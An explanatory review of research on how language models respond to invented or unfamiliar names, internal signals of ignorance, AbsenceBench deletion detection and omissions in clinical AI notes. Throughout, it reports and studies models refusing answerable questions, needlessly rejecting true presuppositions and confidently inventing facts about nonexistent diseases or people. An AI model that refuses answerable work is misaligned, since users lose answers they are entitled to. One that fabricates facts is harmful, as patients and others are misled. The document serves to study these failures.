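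The simplest explanation is that models respond to how familiar a name is. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones when researchers test a model. A model that declines to answer a question about an invented name may therefore be responding only to the name's unfamiliarity, without any information that the thing doesn't exist. Unfamiliarity is a good reason to reply "I don't recognise this disease", but not "there is no such disease", which would mislead a patient who has a rare one.

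Abstaining on a rare concept is excessive only if the model could have answered correctly, and Jung and Gonen did not measure that. Bang and colleagues give a better idea of how much abstention is excessive, because they also asked short questions with answers in Wikipedia. They invented some names by swapping words between real names of species and medicines, and had language models invent businesses, events and products. The second column below is the share of these invented things that the model treated as real.

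| Model | Invented things accepted | Answerable questions refused | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 63.6% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 52.6% |

Caution seems to explain the contrast between Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o, but a readiness to refuse doesn't account for every difference between models. Qwen 2.5-14B accepted fewer invented things than Claude 3 Haiku while refusing only a quarter as many answerable questions. Caution can also be specific to a subject. Gemma models, for example, refused to discuss both invented and real medicines.

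A common way to make models reject false presuppositions is to have them list what a question presupposes, check each item and then answer. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared several such methods with simply asking the question. In almost all settings, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash used web search to check presuppositions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On simpler facts about named people and things, it accepted 76% of the true ones.

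The checkers tended to reject whatever they couldn't verify. This is a problem because most questions are sound. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions put to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13. After they weighted the scores to match that share, simply asking the question gave the best overall results. Their scale penalizes a needless correction as much as going along with a falsehood, but in medicine the falsehood may do more harm.

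### Are the names really absent?

Jung and Gonen also draw a conclusion from missing evidence, treating a name as non-existent because Dolma doesn't contain it. But Dolma's text stops in 2023, and an exact search can miss a name that people write with a hyphen or a different ending.

The discarded candidates give a rough idea of how many real names got through. Of these, 3,402 appeared in Dolma exactly once and 1,895 exactly twice. An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao, a relative of the Good–Turing method, puts the number that a larger sample would reveal at no less than

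f₁² / (2f₂) = 3,402² / (2 × 1,895) ≈ 3,050

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of names seen once and twice. That is about 4% of the 78,572 candidates without a match. Copied web pages distort this estimate, as they do the singleton rate, and a string of words can occur by chance without naming anything.

Jung and Gonen reached a similar figure with a different method. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web for the 2,260 names in their smaller samples, and it labeled 104 of them (4.6%) as real. Leaving these out changed none of the 64 hallucination rates they recalculated by more than 1.12 percentage points. In a second check, they searched Dolma for variants with the same meaning and found at least one for 156 names. Leaving those out changed no rate by more than 1.70 points. The samples therefore contain too few real names to explain the results.

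These checks don't deal with names whose meaning a reader can guess. For example, the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" presumably means skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. The scoring rules count this explanation as an abstention if the model adds a caveat and as a hallucination if it doesn't. A reader can also guess some places, as with the Melbourne film festival.

Questions about dates are a better test, because the parts of a name rarely indicate a date. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the hallucination rate on invented terms falls from 37.0% for meanings to 7.0% for dates, so many of its explanations may have been sensible guesses at what the words meant. Such guesses don't explain the rates on dates for Gemma 3-12B (69.3%) or GPT-OSS-20B at low effort (55.0%).

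Some of the errors look like interpolation. Models hallucinated somewhat more often about names that more closely resembled real ones, although the correlation was only about 0.2. A model asked about "deathinducing excitation" might instead explain the real "death-inducing signaling complex". In the test by Bang and colleagues, a Claude model described the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as native to Mexico. The location may have come from the second half of the name, since the botanist T. S. Brandegee collected plants there.

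An invented name can also enter the evidence that models use. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how researchers posted information online about a fake disease, bixonimania, which chatbots then presented as real. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, chatbots might have suggested it to people whose eyes were sore after too much screen time. Once such information is online, a model that describes the disease may be repeating a bad source instead of filling a gap. Both PhantomBench and HalluLens therefore include methods for generating new names.

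## Signals of ignorance inside the model

A model that declines a question about an invented name may only be responding to how unfamiliar the name is. Researchers can't tell from the reply alone, so they have examined the computation that comes before it. They want to know whether this computation contains a signal that the model lacks an answer and, if so, why the model sometimes answers anyway.

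In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues had models assess their own answers and argued that large models "mostly know what they know". Other researchers then trained probes on models' activations to predict whether an answer would be right, often with 80–90% accuracy. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, objects that a probe may reach this accuracy from the question alone. If a model is poor at history, a probe can predict many of its errors just by recognising history questions.

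### Finding a feature and turning it up

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, has 28 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token. A single number rarely means anything by itself, but a particular combination, called a direction, may.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding meaningful directions. It is a small neural network that converts the model's list x into a much longer list, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from it:

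x ≈ a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each a(x) is the amount of that direction in x, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in rebuilding x and the use of many directions at once, so the network has to describe each state with a few directions. These directions, which researchers call features, are often easy to interpret. Researchers label them by looking at the texts in which they are active.

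To test whether a feature affects what the model does, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its activations as it runs (x + αd) and checking whether its reply changes. They usually compare the result with the effect of adding random directions, since any large disturbance might change the reply.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then looked for features that were active on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, in all four categories.

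Some language models have internal features that are active on names they know, and others that are active on names they don't. In a 2B-parameter model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". A further check used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the features for known names less often.

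Steering showed that the features affect whether the model declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined some of them. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature made refusals slightly rarer. In one example, the model then made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. However, the added directions were about twice as large as the model's own state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

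The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry facts stored under a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attended less to unknown names, and turning up the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features they found also affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining already produces a distinction between known and unknown names, and that post-training connects it to replies such as "I don't know". The connection is imperfect, since Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names when asked whether it was sure it knew them.

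A feature that responds to familiar names also doesn't show whether the model knows a particular fact about the person or thing named. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched an earlier Gemma model for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one was also active in news reports about undisclosed or unexplained events. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, which means it had a 73% chance of ranking a random wrong answer above a random right one. Guessing would give 50%, so the signal was useful but far from reliable.

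### The default reply in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released by Anthropic in October 2024. They replaced part of the model with an approximation built from 30 million features and mapped which features led to a given output token. They then tested the map by altering those features in the original model. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

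One prompt concerns Michael Batkin, a name Claude doesn't recognise. Without the usual conversation format, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When responding as an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The apology starts with a group of "can't answer" features. The conversation format activates them, so they seem to be on by default. The unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the first group. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh these.

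If the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball". On this account, the model declines by default unless there is a signal that it has an answer, so it doesn't need a signal that a fact is missing. Anthropic called this default counter-intuitive.

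Most of the interventions supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

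The circuit can misfire when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features in the Karpathy prompt, Claude eventually declined to name a paper.

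Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to weaken the default reply, even though the model couldn't recall a title. It instead named a well-known paper from his field, as the interpolation hypothesis predicts. This is a single case, but it shows how a model can detect that a name is unfamiliar yet fail to detect that it lacks information about a familiar one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) makes a similar but more general claim in its subtitle, that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness".

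### The commit-abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, by Vy Nguyen and colleagues, examines whole questions rather than names. It covers ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Some of the questions have no known answer, and others come with passages that don't contain the answer.

The probabilities for a reply's first token come from scores, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues picked out 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I", and treated all the others as beginning an answer. They then calculated a margin:

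Δ(x) = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

If the margin Δ(x) is positive, the model favours answering question x. The sign of Δ(x) matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then changed course.

The table shows averages over the ten models. The last two columns give the two kinds of error.

| Dataset | Why some questions have no answer | AUROC | Unanswerable, but the model favours answering | Answerable, but the model favours abstaining |
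|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage doesn't support one | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A supporting document is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| All three | | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

The mean AUROC was 0.811, so a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The models therefore carried information about which questions they could answer. But for 27% of the unanswerable questions, the margin favoured an answer.

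The models also favoured abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions, although the paper presents the problem as one of answering too readily. In MuSiQue, the closest of the three datasets to the case of a deleted passage, needless abstention was much more common than answering an unanswerable question. The two errors also trade off between models. Qwen 3.5 9B favoured answering only 11% of unanswerable questions but favoured abstaining on 45% of answerable ones.

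#### Splitting the margin into parts

A model builds its final state by adding together the outputs of its attention heads and of its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The margin can therefore be written as a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

Here v₁ to v_K are the contributions of the K components, and κ collects the remaining terms. A positive contribution pushes the model towards answering, and a negative one towards abstaining. In one example, Llama 3B received a KUQ question about whether data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. The margin was +7.94, and the layer 19 MLP alone contributed +8.27. Several later components pushed towards abstaining, but too weakly to change the outcome, and the model replied "Yes".

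To find which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues selected 72 to 87 candidates in each model. They gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and trained all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them all.

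A component is labeled "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. These components form the commit-abstain circuit, which excludes components whose gates followed the pressure. The circuit contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

On unanswerable questions, contributions in favour of answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. The running total then fell sharply if the model abstained, but if it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers before falling. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models commit to an answer early and that later components often fail to correct this.

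The gating results are harder to interpret than the names of the two groups suggest. The method compares a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, regardless of whether they are positive or negative. A component that favours abstaining only on unanswerable questions helps separate the two kinds of question, so its gate stays open and it counts as "commitment-promoting".

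This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. Removing the "commitment-promoting" components switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Removing the "abstention-promoting" components switched 17.1% from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, although in four of the ten models more decisions switched from answering to abstaining. The running totals are therefore better evidence for a weak late correction than the component labels are.

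The circuit affects the decision, regardless of how its parts are labeled. Removing the "commitment-promoting" group lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with about 0.07 for removing an equal number of random components.

#### A better rule for abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide whether to abstain based on the contributions of the circuit's components. On held-out questions it decided correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the sign of the margin. A network trained on the same number of random components did no better than the margin. The AUROC also rose, from 0.782 to 0.864, so the gain doesn't come only from choosing a better cutoff.

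Most of the improvement came from abstaining less often on answerable questions, where the rate fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Half the test questions were unanswerable, so the reported figures imply that wrong decisions to answer fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. The network is therefore better at recovering answers that a model would have withheld than at stopping the model from confidently filling gaps.

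The method also worked on two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. On two datasets not used to train the network, its decisions were on average 6.3 points more accurate than decisions based on the margin.

Some of the errors are open to dispute. For example, Ministral 3B was given a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and was asked whose key figures returned to parliament. It replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." The paper counts this as an unsupported answer, although the reply corrects the false premise.

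### Missing knowledge or the wording of the question

Some questions look unanswerable from their wording alone. KUQ contains unsolved problems and questions about the future, which read differently from ordinary trivia. The trained network improved accuracy by 21.6 points on KUQ, but by only 8.0 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7.0 on MuSiQue. More than half of the average gain therefore comes from the dataset whose wording makes unanswerable questions easiest to recognize. The smaller gain on MuSiQue is better evidence that the network responds to missing information, because MuSiQue's unanswerable questions lack the necessary information in their documents.

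Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well a model's errors can be predicted from the question alone. They used a 22.7-million-parameter text model's representation of each question to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The text model was too small to hold much factual knowledge, and the predictor had no access to Llama's activations or answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

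On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the small model reached 0.83 and a probe on Llama's own activations reached 0.89. When Seo and colleagues split the data so that the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70. Most of the probe's original score came from recognising the type of question, but its lead over the small model grew from about 0.06 to 0.13. The pattern was similar for a 70B Llama model. The probe thus seems to detect some information about the model's own knowledge, although the small model may not capture everything that can be inferred from the question alone.

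Seo and colleagues also criticise SelfAware, one of the two datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used to test whether their network transfers. The dataset labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model, however much the model knows about mountains. Success on such questions requires reading comprehension and doesn't show that a model can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

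Familiarity is harder to rule out, because models usually know more about familiar things. Aijaz and colleagues' probes separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95, while popularity, measured by article page views, reached at most 0.60. The probes were therefore measuring more than page views, but page views are only a rough guide to how familiar a name is to a model.

Many tests combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the training cutoff, so a probe can succeed by detecting a recent year. To separate difficulty from dates, Kazei added obscure questions about events before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B's refusals followed the date in the question rather than whether the model knew the answer. It got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong but didn't decline any of them.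 All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after the cutoff, nearly all of which mention a year.

A probe that predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than the best prediction from the question's text and category. Probes that predicted whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer had a larger lead over question-based predictions, at 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. This shows that a model's activations can help predict a refusal, but not that the model has detected a gap.

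Steering experiments support this narrower reading. Pushing Qwen's state along a refusal direction made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of them ended as refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its state, had the same success rate. Pushing the state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how a reply opens, not the knowledge behind it.

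Leaving out the hardest cases can also inflate probe scores. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names that a model knew a little about. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations for known and unknown questions overlap considerably near the boundary between them. There, a model may answer correctly by luck, or incorrectly because it fails to recall something it has stored.

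An and colleagues used a probe to improve abstention training. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B only on the quarter of questions that the probe classified most clearly. Their main score combines answering known questions with abstaining on unknown ones. On TriviaQA, it was 77.1 for Llama and 77.6 for Qwen, compared with 74.4 and 75.0 for ordinary training based on right and wrong answers. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the clear cases contain a signal a model can learn to act on.

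### Probes that do not transfer

If a model had one general signal for "I don't have the answer", a probe trained on one set of questions should work on another. Often it doesn't. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for directions that separate correct from incorrect answers in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A direction found with school science questions worked on similar subjects but failed on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, so they had almost nothing in common. (The paper now has a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.)

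Internal signals may also add little to what a reader can already see. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that ten features of the visible answer text predict correctness at least as well as probes do. It also finds that crude rules for marking answers right or wrong can create a false signal, which persists when researchers test the probe on new data.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) finds that the gain from using hidden states depends on the task. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, partly because the other information already gave nearly perfect predictions.

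Kazei found a signal that transferred between datasets in one model, Llama 3.2 3B. Probes on that model kept about 81% of their advantage without retraining, while the advantage collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a larger Qwen model had nearly the same results as the smaller one.

Training might explain this. Llama 3's developers looked for questions the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to decline them. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. A comparison of three models can't establish the cause, but a model may acquire a general signal of ignorance when developers train it on its own errors.

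## Lines removed from a text

Gaps in a prompt are easier to study than gaps in a model's knowledge, because a researcher can delete a line and know what is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a full text followed by a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program can solve this by comparing the two texts line by line, but the best models of the time often failed.

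### The test and its scoring

The benchmark has 4,302 items of three kinds. The poems come from a Project Gutenberg collection and run from 100 to 1,000 lines. The number sequences are artificial, with steps of 1, 4, 7 or 13 between numbers, and appear in ascending, descending or random order. The code changes come from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed edits to a program. Fu and colleagues removed about 10% of the lines or numbers in each text. In the code, they removed only lines that recorded an edit and appeared just once. Each original and its shortened copy together average about 5,000 tokens.

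For the poems, the prompt describes the copy as a student's recitation and asks the model to list only the lines the student missed. One copy omits the line "To me, I give these weedy rhymes", which stands between "And so, to you, who always were" and "In memory of early times" in the original. An attentive reader might suspect the omission even without the original, because the sentence no longer makes sense and "times" has lost its rhyme.

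The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that are really missing) and recall (the share of missing lines that the model lists).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a 100-line poem has lost 10 lines, and a model lists eight lines as missing, six of them correctly. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 67%. A model that copied out the whole poem would have perfect recall but 10% precision, and its F1 would be 18%. The benchmark pools the counts from all items of one kind before calculating the score.

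### Results from 2025

The table gives some of the scores Fu and colleagues reported in June 2025. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Average | Numbers | Poems | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 71.2% | 95.4% | 87.3% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 69.6% | 96.0% | 72.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 91.4% | 73.5% | 35.7% |
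| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 85.2% | 79.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 57.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking | 30.4% | 29.5% | 38.7% | 23.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7% | 21.9% | 4.9% | 17.3% |

No model scored above 40.0% on code. Mixtral's score on poems was well below the 18% it could have got by copying every poem in full. Yet Mixtral had a perfect score at this length on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find an out-of-place piece of information that a researcher has hidden in a long document.

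Models scored lower on longer poems. Across three models that Fu and colleagues studied more closely, length accounted for about 55% of the variation in scores on poems, 19% on numbers, and 8% on code.

They also varied the share of missing lines from zero to half, and found that models scored worse when fewer lines were missing. They suggest this is because heavy deletion often removes several lines in a row, so a model can copy a continuous passage from the original until it reaches a line that is still in the edited version, whereas scattered deletions force it to stop and start again.

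The scoring alone could produce some of this effect. A model might find 80% of the missing lines and wrongly list 5% of the lines still present. On a 100-line poem, its expected counts would give an F1 of about 58% if five lines were missing and 86% if 50 were, even though it judges each line equally well in both cases. The score rises because there are more missing lines to find and fewer present lines to list by mistake.

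### Added lines and removed lines

To check whether the difficulty came from the format of the task, Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter characters into the poems and code changes, at the same rate as they had removed lines before. The models then had to list the extra lines.

| Model | Poems: added | Poems: removed | Code: added | Code: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5% | 73.5% | 97.1% | 35.7% |
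| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.5% | 30.2% | 92.1% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5% | 32.8% | 86.2% | 29.0% |

The models were better at finding added lines than removed ones, by an average of 56.9 percentage points. They could therefore handle texts of this length and list the lines they found, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between additions and removals. The prompt stated that the added lines were about Harry Potter, so a model could pick them out of a nineteenth-century poem by their subject, without comparing the poem to the original as it had to do to find a removed line.

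A closer control would add lines in the style of the poem. One way is to swap the two texts, so that the shortened poem becomes the "original" and the full poem a copy with extra lines. The correct answer would be the same list of lines as before, and only the order of the texts and the wording of the question would differ. Fu and colleagues always put the full text first in the removal task, so their results can't separate the effect of a missing line from the effect of this order.

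### Attention and the missing key

Fu and colleagues think the cause may be attention, the mechanism through which a token draws on other tokens. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The query represents what the token is looking for, and the keys determine which tokens match. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

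where q is a query, k is a key, d is the number of entries in each, and the sum covers all the tokens that token i can draw on. The head then averages the values of those tokens using these weights. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

One hypothesis is that models miss a removed line because it leaves no tokens in the copy, and therefore no keys for later tokens to attend to. Later tokens can attend directly to an added line because it has its own keys.

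To test this, Fu and colleagues put a placeholder wherever they had removed something. They tried two placeholders, the words "missing line" in angle brackets and a row of ten underscores. The table shows the average scores across poems, numbers and code.

| Model | No placeholder | "Missing line" | Underscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
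| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% | 54.5% |

Scores rose by 35.7%, or about 16 percentage points, when averaged over the three models and both placeholders. The 35.7% is a relative increase, so it is not directly comparable with the 56.9-point difference between added and removed lines. On poems and code alone, the "missing line" placeholder raised scores by about 21 points, a little over a third of that difference.

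### Does the placeholder show a limit of attention?

The placeholder supplies a key, as the hypothesis requires, but it also marks every gap. A model that could not detect gaps could still find each placeholder, look up the preceding line in the original and copy what comes next. The task becomes a search for a marker, which models already do well. Scores should therefore rise whether the model originally struggled because of attention, because it lost its place or because it lacked practice at comparing texts.

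Both placeholders give the model a key to attend to, but "missing line" raised scores by 41.9% on average and the underscores by 29.4%. This also suggests that having a key is not all that matters. The words probably helped more because they explain what the marker means.

In the copy, the line before the gap ends with a newline character and another line follows, so the tokens on both sides could carry the information that something has been skipped. Language models also have a mechanism that could produce this information. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A before, and A appears again, they make B more likely. When a model reads the line before a gap, these heads should favour the line that came next in the original. A different line appears instead, and this mismatch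 could reveal the gap. Fu and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal activations, so it is unknown whether models use induction heads in this way.

The order of the texts may also make removed lines harder to find than added ones. When a model reads an added line in the copy, it can look back at the original and find no match. But it reads a removed line in the original before it has seen the copy, so its computation at that line can't record that the line is missing from the copy. The model has to work this out later, while it reads the copy or writes its answer. If this is the main problem, putting the shortened text first should make removed lines much easier to find, even though that text still has no keys for them.

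When Fu and colleagues moved the instructions from before the texts to after them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems with varied deletion rates fell from 78.8% to 66.1%. The scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick also fell on poems and numbers, while code scores changed little. The drops fit the idea that models do part of the comparison as they read, since a model would be less likely to track skipped lines before it has received the task.

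A missing key doesn't prevent a high score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.4% on the number sequences without thinking, even though a deleted number, like a deleted line of verse, leaves no key. Numbers may be easier for other reasons. In a sequence that rises by four, a jump from 117 to 125 shows that 121 is missing, even without the original. This shortcut doesn't work for sequences in random order, but the benchmark combines all three orders into one score. The sequences are also shorter than the poems, averaging about 1,500 tokens compared with 4,700.

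Reasoning can also help a model work around the problem by letting it write out the original line by line and check each line against the copy. Fu and colleagues suspect that models did something like this, since their reasoning was often several times as long as the document. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 5.7 tokens of reasoning for each token of the original, but thinking raised its average only from 63.6% to 71.2%. Claude's average rose from 66.9% to 69.6%, though it did slightly worse on poems with thinking than without it. Long reasoning is compatible with a weakness in attention but doesn't demonstrate one, because a model that simply had little practice at the task might also copy everything out.

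Training a model on the task tests more directly whether the limit is built in. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on 22 tasks that involve searching or comparing long texts. One was a version of AbsenceBench with sentences deleted from books. They grouped the tasks by how the number of necessary comparisons grows with the length of the text. If two texts of N sentences keep the same order, finding the differences takes about N comparisons. If both are shuffled, it can take N², or 10,000 for texts of 100 sentences.

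The deletion task belongs to the easier group, whose average score after training fell from 0.91 to 0.79 as the texts grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The average for the harder group, which includes the shuffled version, fell from 0.85 to 0.51. These averages also cover tasks such as finding a relevant web page, so they are only indirect evidence about deletions. Qwen3.5 is also an imperfect test of the attention hypothesis, because three-quarters of its layers replace standard attention with a running memory that the model updates as it processes the text.

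### A rerun on a later model

Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Croissant Tasks* that the 2025 scores were not a fixed limit. They tested whether AI agents could recreate published experiments from a standardised description, using AbsenceBench as one example. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 3,278 items, once with the original prompts and once with more general prompts based on the standardised description.

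| | Original prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Poems, F1 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Numbers, F1 | 100% | 100% |
| Code changes, F1 | 44.7% | 23.4% |
| Code changes, recall | 99.9% | 92.6% |
| Code changes, precision | 28.8% | 13.4% |

The deleted lines had no placeholders, yet the model found almost all of them in the poems. It also found nearly all the missing lines of code, but its code scores were low because it listed too many lines that weren't missing. Code changes had 3.8 missing lines on average, but the model listed 13.1 with the original prompts and 26.1 with the general ones. The original prompts tell the model to ignore unchanged lines, which probably explains much of the difference.

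A gap that attracts no attention should lead to missed lines, not false alarms, so the hypothesis doesn't explain the poor results on code, at least for this model. The "missing line" placeholder may have raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code score so much, from 35.7% to 64.9%, because a model that can count the markers is less likely to list extra lines.

The improvement on poems and numbers comes partly from how researchers ran the test. In the first full run, the model often stopped following the instructions on long prompts, and the F1 over all items was 71.3% with the original prompts. Benjelloun and colleagues then split the work into smaller chunks, checked that the outputs were complete and in order, and reran some of the chunks, which raised the F1 to 96.1%.

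In June 2026, the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place with 71.2%. Current models may do much better, but nobody appears to have published results on the full benchmark for a model released in 2026.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can detect the simplest kind of absence. The model is given the full text, and the question suggests that something may be missing. The benchmark also has no matched set of intact copies, so it doesn't measure how often a model reports missing lines when there are none. Fu and colleagues note that it leaves out subtler absences, such as a missing step in an argument. Placeholders don't help when there is no original for comparison, as when a model checks a clinical note for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) accepts the attention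 hypothesis but points out that anyone who knew where to put the placeholder would already have found the gap.

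## Facts left out of clinical notes

In AbsenceBench, the shortened text should match the original line for line. A summary is harder to check, because it is supposed to leave most things out. For example, an AI scribe transcribes a medical consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to sign. The note leaves out nearly everything in the transcript, and a reviewer has to find the few missing facts that matter.

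Fox (2026), in *Inside 847 Production Clinical AI Notes*, describes a scribe's note that recorded a new headache as probably tension-type and treated with paracetamol. Nothing in the note was false, but it left out that the patient's jaw ached when she chewed. In someone over 50, that combination suggests giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness within days.

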